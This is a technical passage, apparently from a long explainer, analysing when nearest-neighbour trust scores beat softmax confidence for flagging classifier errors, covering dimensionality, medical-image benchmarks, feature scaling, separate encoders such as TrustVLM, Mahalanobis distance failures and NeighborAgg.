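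How the relative gap changes as D grows depends on how the classes differ. If the centres are σ apart in every coordinate, each new dimension adds some information about the class. The squared distance between the centres is then D·σ², and the relative gap is D·σ² / (2D·σ²) = 0.5 for any D. If the centres are instead 6σ apart in total, however many coordinates there are, each new dimension adds only noise, and the relative gap is 36σ² / (2D·σ²) = 18/D.

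| Dimensions D | Relative spread | Gap ÷ spread, every coordinate separates the classes | Gap ÷ spread, fixed total separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 512 | 0.06 | 8.0 | 0.6 |

If the total separation between classes is fixed, adding dimensions makes the classes harder to tell apart by distance, as Corbière and colleagues suggest. But if every coordinate helps to separate the classes, distances become more reliable as dimensions are added, even though they also become more alike. Distances therefore stay informative in any number of dimensions when the classes form well-separated clusters. A classifier's last layers may fit this case better than raw pixels do, because training pushes the classes apart in those layers.

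Real features are also rarely independent. If 512 features vary equally in only 19 independent directions, the relative spread is √(2/19), or 0.32, about the same as for 20 independent coordinates. Judging by the size of the layer can therefore greatly overstate the problem, much as it did with the convergence rates.

### Dimension against the results

Applying this to the experiments requires knowing which features Corbière and colleagues used to measure distances. The released code accepts any features, from raw pixels to a layer of the network. The 2020 extension and Corbière's thesis both name the code but not the features.

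The results suggest that the distances were measured in a learned layer, at least for CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour classifier that compares raw CIFAR-10 pixels misclassifies most images. A trust score based on pixel distances would therefore disagree with a good network on most of its correct predictions, and could hardly reach the reported AUROC of 88%.

The two MNIST rows test the dimension explanation whichever distances were used. Both networks classify the same images, yet the trust score gains 14.5 points of AUPR-Error over softmax confidence on one and almost nothing on the other. If the distances were between pixels, they were the same in both rows, and only the predictions differed. If they were between the networks' last hidden layers, the simpler network had 100 dimensions and the convolutional one perhaps 128, the size of that layer in the original experiments. The relative spread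 for independent coordinates would then be 0.14 and 0.125 respectively, a difference too small to matter.

The AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 97.13% with the simpler network to 98.63% with the convolutional one. The trust score's AUROC rose less, from 97.52% to 98.20%, so it lost its lead even though it also got better at ranking predictions.

The two CIFAR datasets provide a second test of whether dimension explains the trust score's shortfall in AUROC. Their images are the same size and both classifiers are VGG-16 networks, so the number of dimensions should be the same for both datasets, whether the distances were computed from pixels or from the penultimate layer. But the shortfall is 3.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100 (3.3 and 1.4 in the five-run averages). Dimension can't explain that difference.

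Dimension could still contribute to the difference between MNIST and the other datasets, whose images contain more pixel values. But those datasets also have more varied images and less accurate classifiers than MNIST, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dimension.

The original experiments did not rule out another explanation, that the network has already used most of the information in its features. The first step of ConfidNet's training gives a rough measure of how much is left, because in that step ConfidNet reads the network's penultimate layer without changing it. The table compares the gains over softmax confidence from this step and from the trust score, using the five-run averages in Corbière's thesis.

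| Dataset and network | ConfidNet's gain, first step only | Trust score's gain |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | +11.2 | +4.9 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | +8.5 | −2.6 |
| SVHN | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | +1.8 | −6.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | −4.5 |

The trust score beats softmax confidence only where ConfidNet improves on softmax confidence the most, and it does worst on the two datasets where ConfidNet improves the least. The match isn't perfect, and the comparison has only five rows. But if a network trained to find errors gets no more from the CIFAR-100 features than softmax confidence does, a ratio of distances between the same features is unlikely to do better, whatever their dimension. This assumes that the trust score used those features.

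CamVid has the largest drop, but it is the weakest evidence about dimension because the trust score was computed from incomplete data. Each image has 172,800 pixels, so the 367 training images contain 63 million labelled pixels and the 233 test images another 40 million. Searching through all of them was too slow, so Corbière and colleagues kept only a small, unspecified percentage of the pixels in each image, chosen at random.

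Thinning the training data in this way can by itself make the trust score less reliable. Suppose a pixel is 1 unit from its own class and 5 from the nearest other class, and the data have ten degrees of freedom. Keeping 1% of the training pixels multiplies the typical distance to the nearest neighbour in the same class by 100^(1/10), or about 1.6. The distance to the other class changes less because most of it is the gap between the classes, so the score falls from 5 to little more than 3. The loss is worst for classes that cover few pixels, such as pedestrians. A correct pedestrian label may get a low score only because the sample left out similar pedestrians in the training set.

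A proper test of the effect of dimension would keep the network, its errors and the training points fixed and change only the number of dimensions. The closest test is still the compression from 512 numbers to 20 in the original experiments, which made little difference to the trust score.

Alibi's *Trust Scores applied to MNIST*, a worked example in the software library's documentation, nevertheless follows the dimension explanation and recommends trust scores for features of low to medium dimension. This is sensible for raw data, where many columns may have nothing to do with the class. But these results give little reason to expect that reducing the dimension of a trained image network's features will be enough to make the trust score beat softmax confidence.

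## Nine confidence scores on medical images

The 2019 comparison used digits, everyday photographs and street scenes. Bernhardt and colleagues ran a similar test on medical images. They compared nine scores on six datasets, and none consistently beat softmax confidence. The trust score did well on four datasets but was clearly worse on the other two. They attributed the poor results to the network's features not separating the classes well.

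### How the benchmark worked

Three of the datasets come from MedMNIST, a collection of medical images shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. The other three have larger images.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Pixels | Classifier's performance | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST | CT slices of the abdomen | 11 | 28 × 28 | 90.2% accuracy | good |
| PathMNIST | colon tissue slides | 9 | 28 × 28 | 83.8% accuracy | good |
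| TissueMNIST | kidney cells | 8 | 28 × 28 | 66.3% accuracy | poor |
| BUSI | breast ultrasound | 3 | 224 × 224 | 74.0% accuracy | good |
| RSNA Pneumonia | chest X-rays | 2 | 224 × 224 | 0.871 AUROC | poor |
| EyePACS | retinas | 2 | 512 × 512 | 0.899 AUROC | good |

The AUROC in the table measures how well the network tells diseased images from healthy ones, not right predictions from wrong ones.

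The classifiers were ResNets, a widely used family of image networks. Bernhardt and colleagues trained each one five times with different random seeds. Six of the nine scores can be applied to the same trained classifier, while the other three require separately trained classifiers.

| Score | What it uses | Needs its own classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | probability of the predicted class | no |
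| DOCTOR | sum of the squared class probabilities | no |
| Monte Carlo dropout | average over runs with random units switched off | no |
| Laplace approximation | uncertainty in the last layer's weights | no |
| Trust score | distances in the penultimate layer | no |
| ConfidNet | a second network that predicts the true class's probability | no |
| SWAG | average over several sampled sets of weights | yes |
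| DUQ | distances to class centres | yes |
| Ensemble | average of three separately trained networks | yes |

All the classifiers used dropout during training, even though Monte Carlo dropout is the only score that uses it at test time. Otherwise, a difference between Monte Carlo dropout and softmax confidence could have come from the training rather than the scores.

Softmax confidence had an AUROC above 75% for finding errors on every dataset. But at a cut-off that wrongly flags 20% of the correct predictions, every score missed a very high share of the errors on most datasets. Ensembles raised accuracy (from 66.3% to 68.2% on TissueMNIST) but did not consistently rank predictions better.

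Bernhardt and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other network designs, DenseNet-121 and WideResNet-50, and again no score beat softmax confidence. They left SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ out of this check because of the computation they require.

ConfidNet led throughout the 2019 comparison but has no consistent lead here, perhaps because Bernhardt and colleagues skipped its second training step, which retrains the feature layers.

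### Poorly separated classes

To find out why the trust score did badly on TissueMNIST and RSNA Pneumonia, Bernhardt and colleagues plotted the training images' penultimate-layer features with t-SNE, which places points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. The classes overlapped more in the plots for these two datasets than in the others.

The number of dimensions can't explain the pattern. The RSNA and EyePACS classifiers are both ResNet-50 networks, whose penultimate layer has 2,048 numbers, yet the trust score did badly on one and well on the other. The other four classifiers are ResNet-18 networks with 512 numbers, and only one of them was a weak case. Image size doesn't explain it either, since the weak cases have 28 × 28 and 224 × 224 pixels and the largest images gave good results. A shortage of training images doesn't explain it, because BUSI has only about 550 and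 wasn't a weak case.

Task difficulty is a more serious rival explanation. TissueMNIST has the lowest accuracy of the four multiclass datasets, and RSNA has the lower AUROC of the two binary ones, though only by 0.028. The main evidence against this explanation is BUSI, where the trust score did well even though the task seems hard. DUQ had exactly 56.1% accuracy there in all five runs, probably because it gave every image the most common label, so the ResNet's 74% is only 18 points better than always guessing that label.

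But BUSI is also the smallest dataset. Its test set has about 156 images, and the classifier gets about 41 of them wrong. With so few errors, an AUROC of 80% would have a standard error of around 4 percentage points, and retraining the network doesn't reduce this if the test images stay the same. So BUSI is weak evidence against difficulty as the cause.

The evidence that class separation explains the trust score's failures is also thin. If overlap between classes had nothing to do with them, the two datasets with the most overlap would still be the two where the score did poorly one time in 15. Bernhardt and colleagues made the plots to explain results they already had, not to test a prediction.

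The plots are hard to interpret quantitatively. t-SNE does not preserve distances between groups, and a two-dimensional plot can't show all the structure in 512 or 2,048 dimensions. The plots also show training images, whose labels the network has already learned, while the trust score is meant for new images. For PathMNIST, the training and test images also come from different clinical centres.

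### Why overlap could hurt distances more than softmax

Softmax confidence also gets worse when classes overlap, so overlap alone doesn't explain why the trust score is affected more. This may be because the last layer can ignore features that don't help identify the class, while ordinary distance counts every feature.

Suppose the first of two features separates the classes, with A at 0 and B at 1, and the second varies widely within both. A test image at (0.1, 5) clearly belongs to A. If the nearest A example is at (0, 7) and the nearest B example is at (1, 5.5), the distances are 2.0 and 1.03, and the trust score for A is only 0.51. A last layer that uses only the first feature would classify this image correctly.

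*Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) gives an extreme example of features that contain information that distances don't reveal. Tran trained 13 networks on skin images in a way that discouraged them from encoding which of two collections an image came from. Distance-based scores separated the collections with an AUROC of about 0.4, which is worse than chance, while ordinary classifiers trained on the same features reached 0.72 to 0.81. The task was to identify an image's source, but distances could also miss information about a classifier's errors.

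Another possible reason is that the trust score uses only one training point per class. Suppose a share p of the training points near an input belong to the predicted class and the rest to one other class, evenly mixed. For each class, the ball that just reaches its nearest point has a random volume, which follows an exponential distribution with a mean inversely proportional to the class's density. In d dimensions, the ratio of the two volumes is the trust score ξ raised to the power d, so

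d · ln ξ = ln(p / (1 − p)) + noise.

The noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.8, however many training points there are.

When most inputs are clear-cut, this noise matters little. An input with p = 0.999 gets a higher trust score than one with p = 0.6 about 99% of the time, but an input with p = 0.9 does so only 77% of the time. A calibrated softmax confidence would order both pairs correctly every time. If a dataset has many less clear-cut inputs, the trust score will rank them worse than calibrated softmax confidence does, even when the features are ideal.

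Using more neighbours reduces the noise. Its standard deviation falls to 1.1 with the second-closest point of each class, the setting in Google's code, and to 0.46 with the tenth-closest.

### How to test the explanation

A direct test would compare the network's accuracy on the test images with that of a nearest-neighbour classifier using the network's penultimate-layer features. If class separation is the cause, the nearest-neighbour classifier should fall furthest behind the network on TissueMNIST and RSNA. Its accuracy alone would not be enough, because a hard task lowers the accuracy of both classifiers.

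Repeating the measurement with more neighbours would help to distinguish between the two possible reasons. Suppose there are two classes, and the more likely one has a probability of 66% for every image. The best possible classifier is right 66% of the time. The single nearest neighbour gives the right label only 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), because its label is also partly random. A vote among fifty neighbours would be right close to 66% of the time. If the vote is still much less accurate than the network, the more likely reason is that the distances include features irrelevant to the class.

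On RSNA and EyePACS, a fair test would label an image diseased when the network gives that class a probability above a half. Bernhardt and colleagues instead set the cut-off so that the network would flag 20% of healthy validation images as diseased. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no such cut-off, so it could disagree with the network for that reason alone.

The benchmark covers three network designs on six datasets, which gives 18 cases for this test instead of six. One could also measure separation directly, as Tran did by dividing the spread between class centres by the spread within classes. Tran found no link between this ratio and how well distances distinguished the two image collections. However, the average ratio ranged only from 4.7 to 4.95 across the three training settings, which is too narrow to show much of an effect.

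### Later comparisons

A later test on skin lesions goes against the class-separation explanation. In *Super-TrustScore*, Naushad and Voiculescu trained a vision transformer on HAM10k, a dataset with seven kinds of lesion. Their t-SNE plot shows considerable overlap between the classes, yet the ordinary trust score beat softmax confidence, both on HAM10k and on two collections with different cameras and patients that they used only for testing.

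The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, lower is better) and the share of the gap between a random and a perfect ordering that each score closes.

| Test set | Accuracy | AURC, softmax | AURC, trust score | Gap closed, softmax | Gap closed, trust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10k | 76.9% | 0.073 | 0.061 | 78% | 84% |
| ISIC 2019 | 51.5% | 0.384 | 0.358 | 30% | 37% |
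| PAD-UFES-20 | 38.7% | 0.521 | 0.486 | 25% | 35% |

These are averages over five runs, and both scores were computed for the same classifiers. The improvement is about the same on all three test sets, even though the classifier gets most of the PAD-UFES-20 images wrong. So the trust score can work despite visible overlap or a hard task.

Naushad and Voiculescu compressed the features with principal component analysis, keeping 90% of the variation, and scaled each image's features to the same overall length. They chose these steps because the distance-based scores did best with them, an advantage that softmax confidence did not have. Bernhardt and colleagues describe no such steps, so this preparation could explain some of the difference between the two studies' results.

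Naushad and Voiculescu also tried averaging the distances over several neighbours, with the number chosen on validation data. This lowered the AURC on HAM10k from 0.061 to 0.054, as one would expect if relying on a single neighbour makes the score noisy. The gains on the other two test sets were only about 2%.

Studies of other feature-based scores mostly agree with the main finding of Bernhardt and colleagues. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compares methods on skin and breast images and concludes that confidence-based scores are typically better at finding errors and feature-based scores at spotting unfamiliar inputs. *FailCatcher*, by pstnmz, provides a newer benchmark that includes TissueMNIST, but its methods include a plain nearest-neighbour distance and not the trust score, so it can't show whether the trust score's poor result on that dataset holds up.

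Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that training concentrates the differences between classes in the directions the last layer uses, so a network could already have used most of the information in the distances. In their experiments on ImageNet photographs, distance scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were consistently worse than softmax at ranking errors.

If they are right, the trust score would keep up with softmax confidence when classes are well separated but have little room to do better. This would fit the results on the four medical datasets where it did well but had no consistent lead. The overlap between the two kinds of score may be far from complete, though. Gogulapati found a rank correlation of only about 0.39 between softmax confidence and distance to the class centre, and suggests that the part of the distance not shared with confidence may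 be mostly noise. That experiment did not include the trust score, which Gogulapati notes might behave differently.

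## Measuring distance in a different feature space

A user can compute the trust score from any set of numbers that describes the input, such as raw measurements, the activations of one of the classifier's layers, or the output of a separate network. The formula stays the same, but the distances change, so a prediction with a high trust score in one feature space can have a low score in another. Even changing the units of one raw measurement can have this effect.

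### The scale of each feature

Suppose a classifier identifies plants by the length and width of their leaves, and predicts species A for a new leaf. The training data contain one leaf of species A and one of species B. The A leaf differs from the new one by 1 cm in length and 2 cm in width, and the B leaf by 4 cm in length and 1 cm in width. Length is in centimetres in both rows of the table.

| Unit for width | Distance to A | Distance to B | Trust score |
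|---|---|---|---|
| centimetres | √(1² + 2²) = 2.24 | √(4² + 1²) = 4.12 | 1.84 |
| millimetres | √(1² + 20²) = 20.02 | √(4² + 10²) = 10.77 | 0.54 |

Recording the width in millimetres multiplies that feature by ten, and the score drops from well above 1 to well below it. The classifier's answer need not change. For example, a decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it would divide the leaves the same way in either unit. Multiplying both features by ten would not change the score, because both distances would grow tenfold.

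The same problem can arise inside a neural network, where the features have no units of measurement to check. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, leaves every logit and softmax confidence the same but changes the distances in that layer, and therefore the trust scores. Training tends to keep the weights from drifting this far apart, but the network's predictions alone do not determine its trust scores.

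A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, which makes the choice of units irrelevant. It also gives every feature the same influence, including those that have nothing to do with the class. The Mahalanobis distance goes further and adjusts for correlations between features too. Its square is

(x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y),

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. If the features are uncorrelated, this is the sum of the squared differences after dividing each one by its feature's standard deviation.

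Scale also complicates comparisons between layers. The trust score may do better in one layer than in another because that layer contains more information about the class, or only because its useful features have larger values. The 2018 experiments, in which late layers gave better results than early ones, did not distinguish between these explanations.

In *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation* (2019), Rajendran and LeVine proposed ALICE, a score that a user can compute at any layer of a network. ALICE treats the layer's activations as the input, fits a Gaussian distribution to each class, and trains additional classifiers on the same activations. The Gaussians can adjust for the scale of the features, and the additional classifiers can learn to ignore irrelevant features. An ordinary distance does neither. Rajendran and LeVine compared ALICE with the trust score and the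 model's confidence because those two also work with any model and need no extra data. This comparison tests whole methods, so even if ALICE performed better, the result would not show which layer is best for the trust score. Finding the best layer would require computing the trust score in each layer for the same predictions, with and without rescaling the features.

### Compressing images with an autoencoder

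An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into fewer numbers and rebuild the input from them. Training it requires no labels. The worked example in Alibi's documentation uses one to turn each 784-pixel MNIST image into 64 numbers, then computes trust scores from those.

The example checks a single-layer classifier that maps pixels directly to ten class probabilities. After five passes through the training data, it classifies 88.6% of the test images correctly. The trust score uses the distance to the fifth-nearest training image of each class rather than the nearest.

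The example compares the trust score with softmax confidence on two random splits of the 60,000 training images, each with 48,000 for training and 12,000 for testing. It plots the same percentile curve for correct predictions as the original experiments. The text describes the trust score's curve as typically higher but gives no figures. The error bands on the plot mean little because they are based on only two splits.

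The example doesn't show that compression helped, because it includes no trust score computed on the raw pixels. The classifier is also unusually weak, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier gets about 97% of MNIST digits right even on raw pixels. If compression preserves most of that accuracy, the trust score checks the classifier against a much more accurate one.

The five highest-scoring images are all clear examples of the digit 1, probably because handwritten 1s look much alike. A new 1 therefore usually has close neighbours and a high score, even if the classifier is no more reliable on 1s than on other digits.

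An autoencoder is also a questionable choice of feature space, because it is trained to reconstruct its input accurately, not to separate classes. The slant and thickness of a pen stroke matter for redrawing a digit, but mostly not for identifying it. The scale of the compressed features is partly arbitrary. The 64 numbers in this example come in four groups of 16. Multiplying one group by ten and dividing the matching weights in the second half of the network by ten would give the same reconstructions but different trust scores. Principal component analysis, which the documentation suggests as an alternative, doesn't have this problem, because it rotates the data and drops some directions, leaving distances along the remaining directions unchanged.

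### A separately trained encoder

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of features. If the trust score uses the classifier's own features, an image that the classifier confuses with another class may also lie close to that class in the feature space, and the wrong prediction will then get a high score. A separately trained encoder may not place the image so close to the wrong class.

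Suppose a classifier and a nearest-neighbour check each misclassify 100 of 1,000 inputs in a two-class problem. The check flags every input on which the two disagree, which are the inputs with trust scores below 1.

| Inputs both get wrong | Errors caught | False alarms | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (similar mistakes) | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 10 (unrelated mistakes) | 90 | 90 | 180 |

Half of the flagged inputs are errors in both cases, because the check is exactly as accurate as the classifier. The check with unrelated mistakes finds 90 of the 100 errors instead of 20, but the operator has to review 180 inputs instead of 40. If the check made 200 mistakes instead of 100, still unrelated to the classifier's, both would get 20 inputs wrong. The check would then catch 80 errors and raise 180 false alarms.

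A separate encoder, however, doesn't reflect how the classifier represents the input. If the classifier tells two car models apart by a small badge that the encoder's features don't capture, many correct predictions will get low scores. The 2018 theorem doesn't help here, because it then compares the prediction with the best classifier that uses only the encoder's features. That classifier has no information about the badge either. The operator therefore can't tell from a low score whether the classifier or the encoder has failed.

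Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, tested a separate encoder on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP can classify an image without any labelled examples. It compares the image with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and a softmax turns the similarities into probabilities. Their method, TrustVLM, adds a second term to the softmax confidence:

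score = p(predicted class) + cos(E(x), P).

Here E(x) is the separate encoder's feature vector for the image, and P is the average of its feature vectors for 16 labelled images of the predicted class. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

TrustVLM's new term measures only how similar the image is to the predicted class. Despite the paper's title, this isn't the 2018 ratio, because it doesn't compare the image with any other class. Suppose the cosine similarity to the predicted class is 0.6. For descriptions scaled to length 1, the distance is √(2 − 2·cos), or 0.89. If the most similar other class has a similarity of 0.2, its distance is 1.26 and the ratio is 1.41, which supports the prediction. If that class has a similarity of 0.8, its distance is 0.63 and the ratio is 0.71, which counts against the prediction.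 TrustVLM's new term is 0.6 in both cases. Other classes affect TrustVLM's score only through CLIP's softmax. Dong and colleagues cite the 2018 score but don't include it in their comparisons, so their results are evidence about separate encoders, not about the ratio.

TrustVLM was tested on ten image datasets with three encoders for the second term: CLIP's own image encoder, and MoCo v2 and DINOv2, which were trained on images without text. The table gives the AUROC in percent. CLIP's predictions are the same in every column.

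| Images | Softmax confidence | With CLIP's image encoder | With DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flower species (Flowers102) | 85.91 | 88.69 | 95.05 |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 76.39 | 82.90 | 85.48 |
| Pet breeds | 89.94 | 89.89 | 90.05 |
| Car models | 81.95 | 83.67 | 82.05 |
| Average of all ten collections | 82.20 | 84.71 | 86.98 |

TrustVLM used 16 labelled images per class, whereas softmax confidence used none. Running TrustVLM with CLIP's own image encoder adds the labelled images but no new network, so that column helps separate the effect of the labels from that of a new encoder. It shows about half of the average gain, and switching to DINOv2 provides the rest. MoCo v2 is also separate from CLIP, but its average is 84.40, slightly below that of CLIP's own encoder. So a separate encoder isn't enough by itself, and its features also have to suit the task.

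The DINOv2 similarity alone had an average AUROC of 77.15%, worse than softmax confidence. The sum of the two did better than either, so their errors must have differed. But the benefit depends heavily on the images. Doubling the weight of the DINOv2 similarity in the sum raised AUROC on the flowers from 95.05% to 97.96%, but lowered it on the cars from 82.05% to 79.82%, which is worse than softmax confidence alone.

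Flowers102 is also a case where a separate encoder is more useful as a classifier than as a check. CLIP alone identified 67% of the flowers correctly. Dong and colleagues raised accuracy to 99% by combining CLIP's probabilities with a classifier based on the same DINOv2 averages. The encoder was good at finding CLIP's mistakes largely because it could identify the flowers itself. Across the ten collections, the combined classifier raised accuracy from 64% to 76%. Its AUROC was lower, at 84.31%, but the area under its risk-coverage curve fell from 0.168 to 0.112. Most operators would be better off with the more accurate classifier.

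The labelled images also need to resemble the ones the classifier will be used on. Dong and colleagues tested this on ImageNet and four variants of it, including sketches and artistic renditions. DINOv2 raised the average AUROC by 2.1 percentage points when the class averages came from images of the same kind as the test images, but by 1.1 points when they came only from ordinary ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because standard networks misclassify them, AUROC fell slightly, from 76.07% to 75.87%.

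Dong and colleagues motivate their method by observing that CLIP separates dogs from seaplanes by a margin of 0.29 when it compares images with images, but only 0.13 when it compares images with text. This is weak evidence by itself because scale matters here, as it did with the unit of leaf width. A margin of 0.29 is less useful than one of 0.13 if similarities within each class also vary three times as much. The AUROC results are better evidence because they depend on how the scores overlap, not on their size.

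### When variation within classes collapses

An encoder built for the right kind of image can still give poor distances. Demirel, Maiorca and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Sample Quality in Conditional Generation under Compositional Shift*, found this with microscope images of cells. They study generated images instead of classifier predictions. Their score estimates the quality of an image generated for a combination of attributes, such as a cell type and a genetic treatment, that may be missing from the training data.

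They also call it a trust score, but a higher value means a worse image. It is the sum of two terms, R and F. R is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the image to the average of all real images. F is based on the margin

M = d(requested value) − d(nearest other value),

where d is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the average real image with that value of the attribute. Demirel and colleagues rescale R and each margin using real images, and average the margins over the attributes.

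M makes the same comparison as the 2018 ratio, but it subtracts instead of dividing and uses class averages instead of nearest neighbours. R measures the absolute distance, which the ratio discards, so R is high for an image far from all the real ones.

To test the score, Demirel and colleagues generated cell images for 50 combinations of cell type and treatment. They ranked the combinations once by average score and once by how much the generated images differed from real ones, then computed the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if one reverses the other. Measuring the difference from real images also requires an encoder, so the table gives two versions. DINOv3 and SigLIP are general-purpose image encoders, while OpenPhenom was built for microscope images.

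| | DINOv3 | SigLIP | OpenPhenom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 1,024 | 1,152 | 2,304 |
| Effective number of dimensions within a class | 16.0 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| Within-class variance in the largest direction | 19% | 23% | 62% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, ordinary distance | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio, Mahalanobis distance | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Rank correlation, quality measured by the same encoder | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
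| Rank correlation, quality measured by DINOv3 | 0.93 | 0.80 | −0.54 |

The paper's text gives a correlation of about 0.05 for OpenPhenom, which matches neither figure in its comparison. OpenPhenom's −0.54 is the fairest figure to compare with SigLIP's 0.80, because both use DINOv3 to measure quality. The negative correlation means that the combinations with better scores tended to have worse images. DINOv3 could be a poor measure of quality for cell images, but OpenPhenom's score also did worst when OpenPhenom was used to measure quality.

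Demirel and colleagues trace the failure to how OpenPhenom's features vary within a class. Images of the same class differ mostly in one direction, which is unrelated to cell type or treatment, and they hardly vary in nearly all the others. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the usual variation in each direction, so it greatly magnifies small differences in the nearly constant directions.

A two-feature example shows how this can go wrong. The first feature separates the classes, with A centred at 0 and B at 2, and has a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second feature is nearly constant, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01 in both classes. A generated image at (0.2, 0.2) clearly belongs with A by the first feature, but the generator has made the second feature slightly too high.

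| Distance used | Distance to A | Distance to B | Ratio for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.28 | 1.81 | 6.4 |
| Mahalanobis | 20.00 | 20.08 | 1.004 |
| Mahalanobis, B's centre misjudged by 0.001 | 20.00 | 19.98 | 0.999 |

The second feature contributes almost the whole Mahalanobis distance, and the ratio falls nearly to 1. A margin is more robust because subtraction removes what the two squared distances have in common. But it fails in the last row, where a tiny error in B's centre makes B the closer class. An error of 0.001 is typical for an average over 100 images. OpenPhenom's features have about 2,300 nearly constant directions in which such errors can add up.

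The signal-to-noise ratios, which compare the differences between classes with the variation within them, fit this explanation. Switching from ordinary to Mahalanobis distance improves the ratio for DINOv3 and SigLIP but worsens it for OpenPhenom. Other parts of the diagnosis are less convincing. Demirel and colleagues found that variation unrelated to the treatment could outweigh the differences between treatments for 78% of images with OpenPhenom, but also for about 70% with the two encoders that worked well.

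They also checked whether the problem came from how OpenPhenom prepares its images. It evens out the brightness of each image and encodes each colour channel of the microscope separately. When they applied both steps to DINOv3, its correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.56. Separate encoding alone reduced it to 0.43. So image preparation can spoil the distances even in an encoder that otherwise works well.

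OpenPhenom's features still contain plenty of information about the cells. Cell type explains about 41% of their variance, compared with 36% for DINOv3. Demirel and colleagues conclude that a classifier needs only a few directions that separate the classes, while a distance-based score needs meaningful geometry in the whole feature space. In the example, a classifier could use the first feature and give the second no weight, but the Mahalanobis distance includes both. The same contrast appeared in Tran's skin images, where ordinary classifiers could tell the two collections apart but distances could not.

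This conclusion applies most directly to Mahalanobis distance, which gives every direction equal weight. Ordinary distance, which the 2018 ratio uses, gives little weight to directions in which the data barely vary, so the ratio might avoid the problem. In ordinary distance, OpenPhenom's signal-to-noise ratio is as high as DINOv3's. However, a direction with large but irrelevant variation can dominate ordinary distances, as OpenPhenom's largest direction might. Demirel and colleagues did not test the 2018 ratio, so there is no direct evidence for either possibility.

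A related failure occurred inside the image generators. Demirel and colleagues trained some generators to make their internal features point in the same directions as DINOv3's. On photographs of faces, scores computed from these features still ranked combinations well, with a correlation of 0.95. On the cell images, the correlation was only 0.09, and filtering by score selected worse images than choosing at random. Matching directions evidently did not preserve the small variations that the Mahalanobis distance depends on. The correlation rose to 0.88 when they instead trained a small network to translate the same generator's features into SigLIP's while preserving those variations.

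Their closest test of a neighbour-based score used the distance to the fifth-nearest real image with each requested attribute, which resembles the denominator of the 2018 ratio. In DINOv3's features, this distance ranked the cell combinations about as well as their own score did, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.91 against 0.87 to 0.90 for theirs. But it didn't work as a filter. With the cut-off set to pass 95% of real images, it accepted every generated cell image, whereas their score accepted only 4% to 6%. A feature space can give a good ranking even when a cut-off chosen on real images doesn't carry over to new ones.

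## Combining neighbour distances with the classifier's own confidence

A trust score is the same whether the classifier made its prediction with 99% confidence or 51%, because the only classifier output it uses is the predicted label. Most classifiers also return probabilities, and a score that combines these with neighbour distances could find more errors than either one alone. This can only work if the distances reveal some mistakes that the classifier's confidence does not.

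### When two signals are better than one

The table divides 1,000 invented predictions into four cases. The neighbours agree if the trust score is above 1.

| Classifier | Neighbours | Possible reason | Predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confident | agree | a typical member of the class | 800 | 8 |
| confident | disagree | the classifier fits this region badly, or the distances mislead | 50 | 20 |
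| unsure | agree | the classifier makes poor use of the features | 100 | 20 |
| unsure | disagree | a borderline input, or a mistake | 50 | 30 |

Suppose an operator has time to check 150 predictions. Checking all the unsure ones finds 50 of the 78 errors. Checking the 100 with disagreeing neighbours and then 50 of the remaining unsure ones finds about 60. The second plan skips 50 unsure predictions that contain about 10 errors and adds the 50 confident predictions with disagreeing neighbours, which contain 20.

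Distances can also predict errors without adding anything to confidence. Suppose instead that 4% of confident predictions and 30% of unsure ones are wrong, whatever their neighbours. Disagreement would still look like a useful warning, because 17% of predictions with disagreeing neighbours would be wrong, against 7% of the others. But this is only because disagreement is more common among unsure predictions. Distance adds information only if

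P(wrong | confidence, distance) ≠ P(wrong | confidence).

Testing whether the trust score adds information to the classifier's confidence requires comparing predictions made with the same confidence. A high AUROC for the trust score isn't enough, and neither is a low correlation between the two scores. *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) makes this comparison for image networks, using the average distance from an input to its nearest neighbours in the penultimate layer. At a given confidence, accuracy can vary with this distance. The effect tended to be larger in more accurate networks, and temperature scaling left it about the same. The neighbours could belong to any class, so the distance measures how unusual an input is, not whether its neighbours support the prediction.

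### NeighborAgg

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, proposed NeighborAgg, which learns from labelled examples how to weigh the two signals. It scores a prediction in four steps:

1. Find the K nearest training examples in each of the C classes, and turn each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d).
2. Put the C·K similarities in a list h and the classifier's C probabilities in a list p.
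3. Compute t = softmax(Wᵀ σ([W_h h, W_p p])), where W_h, W_p and W hold learned weights and σ is a simple nonlinear function.
4. Return the entry of t for the class that the classifier predicted.

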